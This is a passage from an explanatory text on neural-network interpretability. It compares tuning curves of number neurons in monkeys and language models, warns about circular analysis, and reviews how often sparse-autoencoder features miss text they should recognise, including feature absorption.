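A defender of distributed codes could accept all of Gale and colleagues' measurements and still object to the standard, because the network can recognise lamps without any single hidden unit doing so alone. The quiet unit is nearly useless as a detector, with a hit rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But if a network had 100 such units for the same class, all firing independently, a later unit that fires when at least three of them are active would detect 88% of the class, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Real units tend to share some errors, so they would combine less well, but none of them would need to be a good detector for the group to detect the class.

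Units can also be selective for something other than an object. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports that many AlexNet units respond to the curvature of an object's outline much as neurons in monkey area V4 do. The units that matched V4 neurons better were in the middle and deeper layers, and they also kept their preference when the shape moved. AlexNet was not trained on these simple shapes. Because many objects share a curve, such a unit would fail every test for a lamp detector, but its response is orderly and could help identify any of those objects.

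Fereidouni and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. A unit that responds to several concepts can still help distinguish them if it responds at a different level to each. They found that suppressing only the levels typical of one concept usually removed that concept more selectively than switching the unit off.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a low hit rate that a unit does nothing, but it is a weaker defense of the usual reading of an SAE feature. Researchers who label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and treat its activation as a sign that the model is representing the bridge are using the feature as a detector. If the feature is one of many units that together carry this information, they would have to read the whole group to know whether the model is representing the bridge.

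## Number neurons and tuning curves in 17 language models

Hit rates and false-alarm rates apply to concepts that are either present or absent in an input. Some properties, such as the angle of a line or the size of a number, come in degrees. A researcher can vary such a property in steps and plot a unit's mean response at each step. Neuroscientists call this plot a tuning curve. It shows whether the response has a peak, where the peak is, and how fast the response falls on either side.

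### Orientation and number in the brain

The textbook example is orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex. A neuron there might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 times when the bar tilts 20 degrees to either side, and hardly at all when the bar is horizontal. Its tuning curve is bell-shaped and peaks at vertical. Other neurons' curves peak at other angles, and together they cover every orientation. The angle can't be determined from one neuron's firing rate, because 20 spikes a second could mean a tilt to the left or to the right. A second neuron with a different preferred angle would fire at different rates for the two tilts, which distinguishes them.

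Andreas Nieder and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys with bell-shaped tuning curves for number. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* shows a prefrontal neuron that was tested with 1 to 30 items and responded most to six. According to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, humans, monkeys and birds have neurons with such peaks. The curves widen as the preferred number grows, which fits the fact that large numbers are harder to tell apart than small ones.

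Other number neurons have monotonic tuning curves, which have no peak. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) described parietal neurons whose responses keep rising or keep falling as the number of items grows from 2 to 32.

Whether a curve looks bell-shaped or monotonic depends on the range tested. The neuron that preferred six would have seemed to rise steadily if the researchers had stopped at five. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) showed two monkeys numbers from one to five, as dots or Arabic numerals, and the monkeys had to make the matching number of hand movements. While the monkeys were planning the movements, 85 of 247 neurons responded to number regardless of format. Of these, 40 responded most to one and 12 to five. These 52 neurons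 peaked at an end of the range, so their curves may be monotonic.

Seidler and colleagues selected these neurons with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the mean response differs between numbers in any pattern, so it doesn't favour bell-shaped tuning curves over straight ones. A neuron passed if number had a significant effect at the 1% level and neither format nor the combination of number and format did. Passing doesn't establish that a neuron responds the same way to every format, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when there are too few trials.

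### Which variables in text have a scale

Researchers also use this method on artificial networks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) measured how neurons in the image network InceptionV1 responded to artificial curves drawn at many angles. Each curve-detecting neuron had a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation, and together the neurons covered nearly the full circle. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) made the same plots for SAE features and found curve detectors that filled gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations.

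A tuning curve needs a variable whose values have an order and a distance that researchers can measure independently of the model. Numbers, dates, places (by latitude and longitude) and a token's position in a text meet this condition, but concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and grief do not. A researcher could ask people to rate passages for sarcasm from 1 to 10, but the scale would depend on the raters, and the step from 2 to 3 might not equal the step from 8 to 9. A researcher could also use another network to measure each passage's distance from a concept, but the curve would then depend on that network's geometry, as the MonoSemanticity score does.

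The most thorough study of tuning curves for language-model features is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without being told how many characters each contains, so it has to work out how long the current line is. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose, inserted new ones at line widths of 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activation at each position in the line, counted in characters. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

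Ten features had smooth curves. One, for example, was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most character counts, two features were active. Features that were active further along the line had wider ranges, and the curves of number neurons widen in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues needed the artificial text because, when they had only read the passages that activated the features, they found dozens that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart.

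A tuning curve can also hide a feature's dependence on a second variable. Three of the features were active over the same range, about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at every line width, another more in text with long lines, and the third mainly when the line was about to end. Plotted against character count alone, all three would seem to represent the same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues also predicted the character count accurately from a weighted sum of the model's activations after its second layer ($R^2$ = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Yet the average activations followed a twisting curve through about six dimensions rather than a straight line, and each feature covered one stretch of the curve. An accurate linear prediction from a whole layer is therefore compatible with units that have bell-shaped tuning curves.

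### Bell-shaped and monotonic neurons in language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for number neurons in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. At the number's token, they recorded the activations of the artificial neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. This gave each neuron a 40-point tuning curve.

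Every model had neurons that responded strongly to number. Wu and colleagues used some of the numbers to choose the neuron with the strongest linear correlation with number, then measured its correlation on the others. That second correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across the models.

When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with number, they found only monotonic curves among the top-ranked neurons in all 17 models. The ranking makes this nearly inevitable. A neuron with a symmetrical peak at 20 responds equally to 10 and 30, so its linear correlation is close to zero and it never ranks near the top.

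Wu and colleagues then fitted a parabola to each neuron's responses to some of the numbers and ranked the neurons by how well the parabola predicted their responses to the rest. Among the top 30 in each model, they counted a neuron as bell-shaped if its parabola opened downwards, peaked between 5 and 36, and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line did.

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped among the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
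|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

Every model had hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped neurons with a good fit, including the models with none among the top 30. A researcher who used only the linear ranking would have concluded that language models, unlike brains, represent number with monotonic neurons.

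Wu and colleagues call the parabola ranking "shape-agnostic", but it still favours some shapes. Suppose a neuron's response rises from 1 to 10 and then stays level up to 40. A straight line explains 46% of the variance in its responses, and a parabola explains 83% and peaks at about 26. The neuron therefore counts as bell-shaped although its response never falls. For a neuron with a narrow bell around 20 (a standard deviation of 2), a parabola explains only about 25% of the variance, so this neuron would rank below many monotonic neurons with mediocre fits. The data are good evidence that the linear ranking hid neurons with curved responses, but weaker evidence for how many of these neurons have a true peak. Wu and colleagues plot one that does, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 18.

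They also give a theoretical reason to expect a monotonic code. Suppose a model stores each number $n$ as a single quantity $\phi(n)$ between 0 and 1 and reads it back with a fixed amount of noise. It can distinguish two numbers more easily if their values of $\phi$ are far apart, so the best code spreads out the numbers that occur most often. If $p(n)$ is the frequency of $n$ and training rewards distinguishing numbers in proportion to their frequency, the best code has

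$$\phi'(n) \propto p(n)$$

If frequency falls as $1/n$, then $\phi(n)$ grows as $\log n$, which always rises but does so more and more slowly.

This argument applies to the stored quantity, not to the neurons that carry it, because neurons with overlapping bell-shaped tuning curves can carry the same quantity. Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason why a model might not use a single line. To keep 150 character counts far enough apart along one line, the model would need very large activations for the highest counts. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without such large activations.

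### Digits and words

A neuron whose response peaks at 17 might respond to the quantity or to the characters "17". Diester and Nieder (2007) studied the same question in monkeys in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*. They trained two monkeys for months to match the numerals 1 to 4 with the corresponding numbers of dots, then measured each neuron's tuning curves for numerals and for dots. The two curves correlated significantly more than in shuffled data for 157 of 692 neurons (23%) in the prefrontal cortex, but for only 8 of 437 in the parietal cortex. The correlation dropped when a monkey responded wrongly to a numeral, which suggests that the match between the curves matters for the monkey's behaviour.

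Wu and colleagues compared each bell-shaped neuron's curve for digits ("17") with its curve for words ("seventeen"). They had selected the neurons using only digits, so the selection could not directly inflate the agreement with the words. The average correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, and it exceeded 0.5 for 73–83% of the bell-shaped neurons in these families.

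As a baseline for these figures, randomly chosen neurons in the same models had average correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. One likely reason is that digits and words share properties other than quantity. For example, small numbers are common in both forms, and the numbers from 21 to 29 have two parts in both. Neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves had higher correlations than the baseline in every model of the three families. The margin was wide in Phi but modest in Ministral, a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters.

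The evidence is weaker in Qwen. The correlation was below 0.56 in six of the seven models and only 0.01 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so bell-shaped neurons there may respond mainly to particular digits. The seventh model, with 72 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.64. Part of the difference between families could come from how each model splits text into tokens. Some models keep "17" as one token, while others split it into "1" and "7", so the last token is the same for 7, 17, 27 and 37.

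Like relative tolerance in the monkey studies, this correlation does not depend on the height of the curves, so a neuron that responded a tenth as strongly to words as to digits could still have a correlation of 1.

### Circular analysis

Wu and colleagues selected neurons on some of the numbers and scored them on others to avoid circular analysis, which is choosing units and measuring them on the same data. Choosing the units with the largest measured effect partly selects those whose measurements were inflated by noise, so scoring them on the same data overstates the effect.

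Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 neurons on 20 numbers, and every response is pure noise. A single neuron's correlation with number will average zero and usually fall between -0.45 and 0.45, but the highest correlation among the 10,000 neurons will typically be about 0.75. That neuron's responses would show a clear upward trend when plotted, and an ordinary significance test would give P < 0.001, because the test doesn't correct for picking the highest of 10,000 correlations. On 20 new numbers, the same neuron's correlation would again average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

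More neurons make the problem worse. A model with 8 billion parameters has roughly half a million MLP neurons, and the best of half a million noise neurons would reach about 0.85. If Wu and colleagues had measured their weakest model's score of 0.68 on the same numbers they used to select neurons, noise alone could therefore explain it.

A language model has no recording noise, but the responses of some neurons will still line up with number by chance, because each neuron also responds to incidental properties of the 20 prompts, such as a particular digit. Repeating the same prompts would give the same activations and the same false trend, so the researcher needs new prompts.

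Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that splitting the data into training and test halves doesn't prevent the error if the selection has already used all the data. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From all the data, they selected the locations in the brain where activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The decoder identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the locations without using the test data, accuracy for the task fell to chance and accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%.

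Of 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis. The resulting distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 were wrong.

Tuning curves are especially vulnerable because researchers often group neurons by preferred number and then average the curves within each group, which itself creates a peak. If a neuron's responses to five numbers are just noise, its highest response will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, and the other four will average 0.29 below it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues generated random responses for 500 simulated neurons and grouped them by which of seven smooth curves fitted best. The group averages showed strong and highly significant tuning.

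Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, used a similar simulation to challenge a report of number neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves in monkeys without number training. None of their simulated neurons had a bell-shaped curve. Half rose with the logarithm of the number and half fell with it, plus noise. Without noise, every rising neuron would prefer five and every falling neuron would prefer one. With noise, some neurons happened to respond most to two, three or four, and the average curves of these groups looked bell-shaped. As in the monkey data, most neurons preferred one or five. The simulation shows that monotonic neurons could have produced the published curves, but it does not prove that the real neurons were monotonic.

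Measuring the tuning curves twice helps to distinguish real peaks from noise. If noise alone gave a monotonic neuron its peak at three, the peak should disappear in a second set of trials. Seidler and colleagues compared tuning curves from two halves of their data and found that the curves and preferred numbers were reliable. Their evidence for peaks inside the range is still limited for some numbers, as only five neurons preferred three.

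Wu and colleagues measured the size of this inflation in language models, though for neurons that respond to concepts such as Paris and not for number neurons. They used $d'$, which is the distance between a unit's mean response with the concept and its mean response without it, measured in standard deviations. The usual formula is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

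where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation with the concept, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those without it.

In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a $d'$ of about 6 on the sentences used to select them, but only about 2 on new sentences. If the responses are normally distributed with equal spread and the cutoff is midway between the means, these $d'$ values give the following rates.

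| $d'$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.99999 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |

A nearly perfect detector thus becomes one that gives a false alarm on about one in six sentences without the concept. For several concepts, the held-out value was below the level that Wu and colleagues obtained for pseudo-concepts, which should have no neurons of their own. The selectivity of the neurons found for those several concepts may have come entirely from the search.

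Searching through millions of SAE features would inflate selectivity in the same way, but the size of the drop would probably differ because features are inactive on most inputs and there are more candidates.

### Testing the tuning curve of a feature

Wu and colleagues studied neurons, so their percentages do not carry over to SAE features. They also used a single sentence, and a neuron that responds to 17 in "The number is 17" may not respond to it in a price or an age. Testing numbers above 40 might show that some of the monotonic curves are actually bell-shaped. The comparison between families is also uncertain, because all the Qwen models were base models, with no further training to follow instructions, while most of the others had such training. This difference in training does not explain the whole difference between families, because Phi-4 is also a base model and 27% of its top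 30 neurons were bell-shaped.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a feature with the auto-interpretation label "numbers around 20". A sound test could work like this:

1. The researcher writes sentences in several settings, such as prices, ages and page numbers, and puts every number from 1 to 200 into each. The range should extend well past the apparent peak.
2. If the feature comes from a search through the dictionary, the search uses only some of the settings. The selection should allow any shape, as the analysis of variance in Seidler and colleagues' study does.
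3. The researcher measures the tuning curve in the remaining settings. Holding out every second number is not enough, because a feature that responds to a leading "2" would have the same bump from 20 to 29 in the odd and the even numbers.
4. The researcher shuffles the numbers and repeats the whole search, to find out how good the best curve would be by chance.
5. The researcher compares the curves for digits and words, and reports the height and position of each peak as well as the correlation.
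6. The researcher varies other properties that could produce the same curve, such as the number of characters or how common the number is in text.

The width of a feature's curve may also depend on the dictionary, since a wider SAE could divide the same range among more features. Gurnee and colleagues checked this for character counts and found similar curves in three dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting in the features that also depended on line width. Researchers should repeat the check for each new variable.

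Correlation compares curves poorly when a feature is very narrow. If a feature fires only on "20" among digits and only on "twenty-one" among words, the correlation between its two curves over 40 numbers is −0.03, the same as if it had fired on "twenty" and on "3". The distance between the peaks distinguishes these two cases. A feature that fires only on "20" and "twenty" has a correlation of 1, but each curve has only one point above zero and so gives no evidence that the feature follows a scale. For such a feature, hit rate and precision are more useful than a tuning curve.

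## How often a feature fires on text it should recognise

To measure a feature's hit rate, a researcher needs a set of texts on which the feature should fire. Choosing these texts is difficult because researchers usually rely on the feature's label, which is based on texts on which the feature did fire.

### What the top-activating texts leave out

Researchers usually characterise a feature by running the model on a large body of text, listing the passages where the feature is most active, and looking for what they have in common. For large dictionaries, a language model reads the list and writes the auto-interpretation label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which proposes a different method, notes that such labels can be too broad, fail to distinguish similar features, or miss a feature's effect on the output.

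A feature's top examples show only its strongest activations, and weaker ones may occur on different text, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The research group EleutherAI (2024) compared ways of choosing examples for labelling GPT-2 features. Labels based only on the top examples were too narrow and predicted a feature's activity less well than labels based on examples from its whole activation range.

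The list also can't contain any misses, because it includes only passages on which the feature fires. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "don't" would be too narrow, and the label "the word stop" would be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that the public database Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which responded instead to code in one programming language, Dart. A hit rate based on the Neuronpedia label would have been close to zero even if the feature detected Dart code perfectly.

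A feature's score can depend heavily on the text used to test it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model label about 250 features and another use the labels to predict which passages activate each feature. They repeated this with four bodies of text, and with new random draws from the same one. In the small model Pythia-160M, the average ROC area of the predictions stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Stable differences between features accounted for only about 15% of the variance in scores across bodies of text and 18% across random draws, even though this scoring method was the most stable of the four they tried. Some of the change between bodies of text may be real, because a feature for computer code will have few good examples in Wikipedia, but that can't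 explain the change between draws from the same text.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on about 625,000 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels. They picked neurons at random from the final layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

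Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

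Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences to find out how common this was, without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for some direction or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. The random directions are a more serious problem, because they also had coherent top-activating texts. Nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept, so coherent top-activating texts are weak evidence that a direction represents one.

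Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so these neighbours differ between collections. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

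Some directions had a consistent meaning. In each collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of the neuron-word pairs examined. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than expected by chance.

SAE features offer some protection against this illusion because they are inactive on most text. If a collection lacks a feature's concept, the feature may not activate on any passage, which would alert the researcher. A BERT neuron, by contrast, has a value for every sentence, so every collection has a top ten. But a polysemantic SAE feature could still produce a different coherent list in each collection, so it is still worth reading the top texts from more than one collection.

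### Searching ordinary text for the concept

To find the texts a feature misses, a researcher can select texts that contain the concept without looking at the feature's activations, since lists of texts that activate the feature leave out the misses. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) did this in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 128-token snippets of text for relevance to the concepts of four features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to yield enough snippets.

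Each of the three features failed to fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for relevance. The brain science feature did not fire on a passage about how scars stop nerve fibres from growing, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. Other features in the dictionary fired on more of the snippets, but they often fitted the concept less closely. The feature that fired most often on the brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people.

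These results could mean that the features are unreliable or that their labels are too broad. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that several features together cover a concept. One such feature fired close to the word "brain", often where the original feature did not.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They mainly studied an SAE with about one million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Their method has four steps:

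1. They run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong activations. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. They show the 15 passages to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. They ask for new passages that share what the examples have in common and vary in the ways the examples vary.
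3. They run ten of the new passages through the original model and the SAE.
4. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it.

In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because the labels were sometimes too general.

Most features did well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. The interpretability score, which measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity. So a researcher can't infer from a good interpretability score that a feature has few misses.

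Ten passages give only a rough estimate for any one feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 features may be more sensitive than they appear. The same feature would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

The low scores could also have come from bad test passages. To check this, Tian and colleagues asked raters to compare new texts with examples that activate a feature. The raters, who included at least one of the paper's authors, did not know where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated to the examples.

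This is good evidence that most of the misses are real. With so few texts, though, the difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the missed texts may be noticeably worse than the true ones. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have failed because the generated passages began with the words meant to activate the feature, leaving no earlier context.

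In this test, high sensitivity means only that a feature fires reliably on text similar to the examples that already activate it. Suppose a feature labelled "koalas" fires on koalas only in photo captions. All 15 examples will be captions, so the language model will write more captions, and the feature can score 1 while missing every mention of koalas in encyclopedias and news stories. The method of Turner and colleagues instead measures how much of a named concept a feature covers.

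### Wider dictionaries and rare features

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, including one meant to avoid the problems of wide SAEs, and it persisted when they adjusted for how often the features fire.

These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues needed 15 activating passages per feature, so they dropped rare features. They also dropped any feature that was inactive on more than 10% of its own examples after those were cut to short passages, because it would probably fail on short generated texts too. Filtering removed 51% of the features they examined at the smallest SAE width and 79% at the largest, so the average for the widest SAEs mostly describes common features that need little context.

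The trend held with other cutoffs for the second rule, so that rule probably didn't cause it. But these data don't show how sensitive the missing features are. Many of the features a wider dictionary adds are rare, and features that depend on long passages may be among the most interesting.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying the width and the number of active features, $k$, independently. They measured how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it, and looked at rarer features separately.

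| What changed | Settings | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per input ($k$) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.50 |
| SAE width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.58, 0.59, 0.57 |

Sensitivity fell as $k$ rose and hardly changed with width. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition for the $k$ active places. In one example, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence, the last rank that stays active when $k$ is 128. On a paraphrase with the same meaning, it ranked 155th, so its activation became zero. Across all features, those closest to the cutoff were inactive on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

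Huang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Huang and colleagues used much narrower dictionaries, and their "rare" features fired on 0.5–5% of inputs, a rate that would be high in a dictionary of a million features. They also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens.

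They then added a training penalty for any feature that falls below its competitors on a paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.47 to 0.56 without making the SAE's approximation much worse. The gain was small in a Qwen model and absent in a Gemma model.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Some misses result directly from how SAEs are trained. When researchers widen a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. For example, features for algebra and geometry might replace one for mathematics. This feature splitting does little harm if the narrower features are easy to find, because a researcher can combine them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome outcome, feature absorption, in which the broad feature survives but stops firing wherever a narrower feature fires.

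Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra by perpendicular directions $m$ and $a$, each of length 1. Algebra is part of mathematics, so a passage about algebra has the activation $m + a$, while a passage about other mathematics has just $m$. An SAE with two features can reproduce both activations exactly in two ways. Its sparsity penalty is the sum of each active feature's activation times the length of its direction.

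| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "mathematics" feature | $m$ | $m$ |
| Direction of the "algebra" feature | $a$ | $m + a$ |
| Active on other mathematics | "Mathematics" (penalty 1) | "Mathematics" (penalty 1) |
| Active on algebra | Both (penalty 2) | "Algebra" only (penalty 1.41) |

Both dictionaries have zero error, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty, so training favours it. If 200 of 1,000 mathematical passages are about algebra, the absorbing dictionary's "mathematics" feature has a hit rate of 80%. Its precision is still 100%, and all its top-activating texts are about mathematics, so the usual inspection would not reveal that it misses the algebra passages.

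Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower concept was present.

They then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the concept because the right answer is always known. One feature fired on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short" a feature for that word fired instead. Removing the "short" feature's activity greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. The removal had almost no effect when they first took out the part of the feature's direction that carries the information "starts with S". So on this word, the "short" feature supplied the first-letter information in place of the feature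 for S.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably understates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly fires in its place.

Tian and colleagues' test could easily overlook absorption. If a "mathematics" feature never fires on algebra, its 15 examples contain no algebra, and a language model that imitates those examples may not write any either. The feature could then have a sensitivity of 1 even though it misses all algebra.

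### Faults of the dictionary and facts about the model

A feature is only an estimate of what the model represents. If it does not fire on a passage, the model may not represent the concept there, or it may represent the concept but the SAE has assigned the information elsewhere.

For the word "short", the evidence suggests that the feature failed to fire because of the SAE, not the model. The model could name the first letter, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) could read the letter from the same activations. Theoretical work supports this. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts form a hierarchy, such as dogs and breeds of dog, training can settle on a solution with absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in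 which the broad feature comes to mean "none of the narrower categories". More careful training with the same objective would therefore probably not remove absorption.

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite loss, in which one broad feature replaces several narrow ones. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates the penalty at which this switch occurs. If $k$ narrow concepts are active together and each differs from the shared direction by $\alpha$, the threshold is $\lambda_c = \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, or 0.375 for three concepts with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The same model could thus appear to represent "apple", "banana" and "pear" separately or only "fruit", depending on the penalty the researcher chose.

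Other misses may come from the model rather than the feature. Turner and colleagues counted an online discussion of tunnel-boring machines as a miss for transit infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it highly relevant, but the model under study, Claude 3 Sonnet, may have represented it as engineering. A researcher could check by training a linear probe for the concept on other passages and applying it to the missed ones. If the probe succeeds, the information is present and the feature misses it. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the concept there, or may represent it in a form the probe can't read. A successful probe might also rely on something that only accompanies the concept, which is why Chanin and colleagues added the ablation.

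Tian and colleagues describe absorption as one cause of poor sensitivity, but they did not measure how many of the features' misses it explains. The decline in sensitivity with width resembles the trade-off between selectivity and tolerance in monkey neurons, though the training penalty may have caused the decline.

### Testing descriptions of monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have recently adopted a similar procedure, with generated pictures in place of generated texts. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied 438 neurons in area V1 of macaques and 205 in V4. It used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response to any image, because a monkey could not be shown a million pictures.

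For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses. A language model used detailed captions of these pictures to describe what the neuron prefers, such as a glossy, eye-like shape. An image generator produced new pictures from the description. The researchers adjusted the position, size and rotation of each picture to suit the neuron and used the twin to predict the response. For neurons with enough background firing, they did the same with the 15 pictures that lowered the response most. As a baseline, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

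| Area and target response | Neurons that reached it with pictures from the description | With random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to each neuron's predicted responses to the photographs. The large gap from the baseline is strong evidence that the descriptions contain information about what drives most of these neurons, at least as the twin models them. Lad and colleagues have not yet shown the generated pictures to a monkey. They also kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, which excluded 48% of those recorded in V4, so this result has a filtering problem too.

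The 96% figure is the share of neurons whose best generated picture passed the threshold, whereas Tian and colleagues measured the share of all generated texts that worked. If each picture had only a 30% chance of passing and the researchers made ten per neuron, at least one would pass 97% of the time. A description can therefore pass this test even if the neuron doesn't respond to most pictures that fit it.

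Researchers who study language models can run the same loop without a twin, because they can feed each new text to the model itself. They can also run it twice, once with texts written from the label and once with texts written only from the examples. If the feature fires much more often on the second set, the label is probably inaccurate. If it often fails to fire on texts from both sets, the feature is probably unreliable.

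The search for low responses has no direct equivalent for SAE features, since their activations can't fall below zero. A more useful version would look for misses, which are passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. The researcher could start with a passage that activates the feature, ask a language model to change one aspect at a time, such as wording, genre or subtopic, and keep the versions that no longer activate it. Blind raters would check whether these still contain the concept, and the next round would start from those that do. This search could find the missing algebra, but asking for more passages like the first 15 probably wouldn't.

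## The same sentence in different languages and scripts

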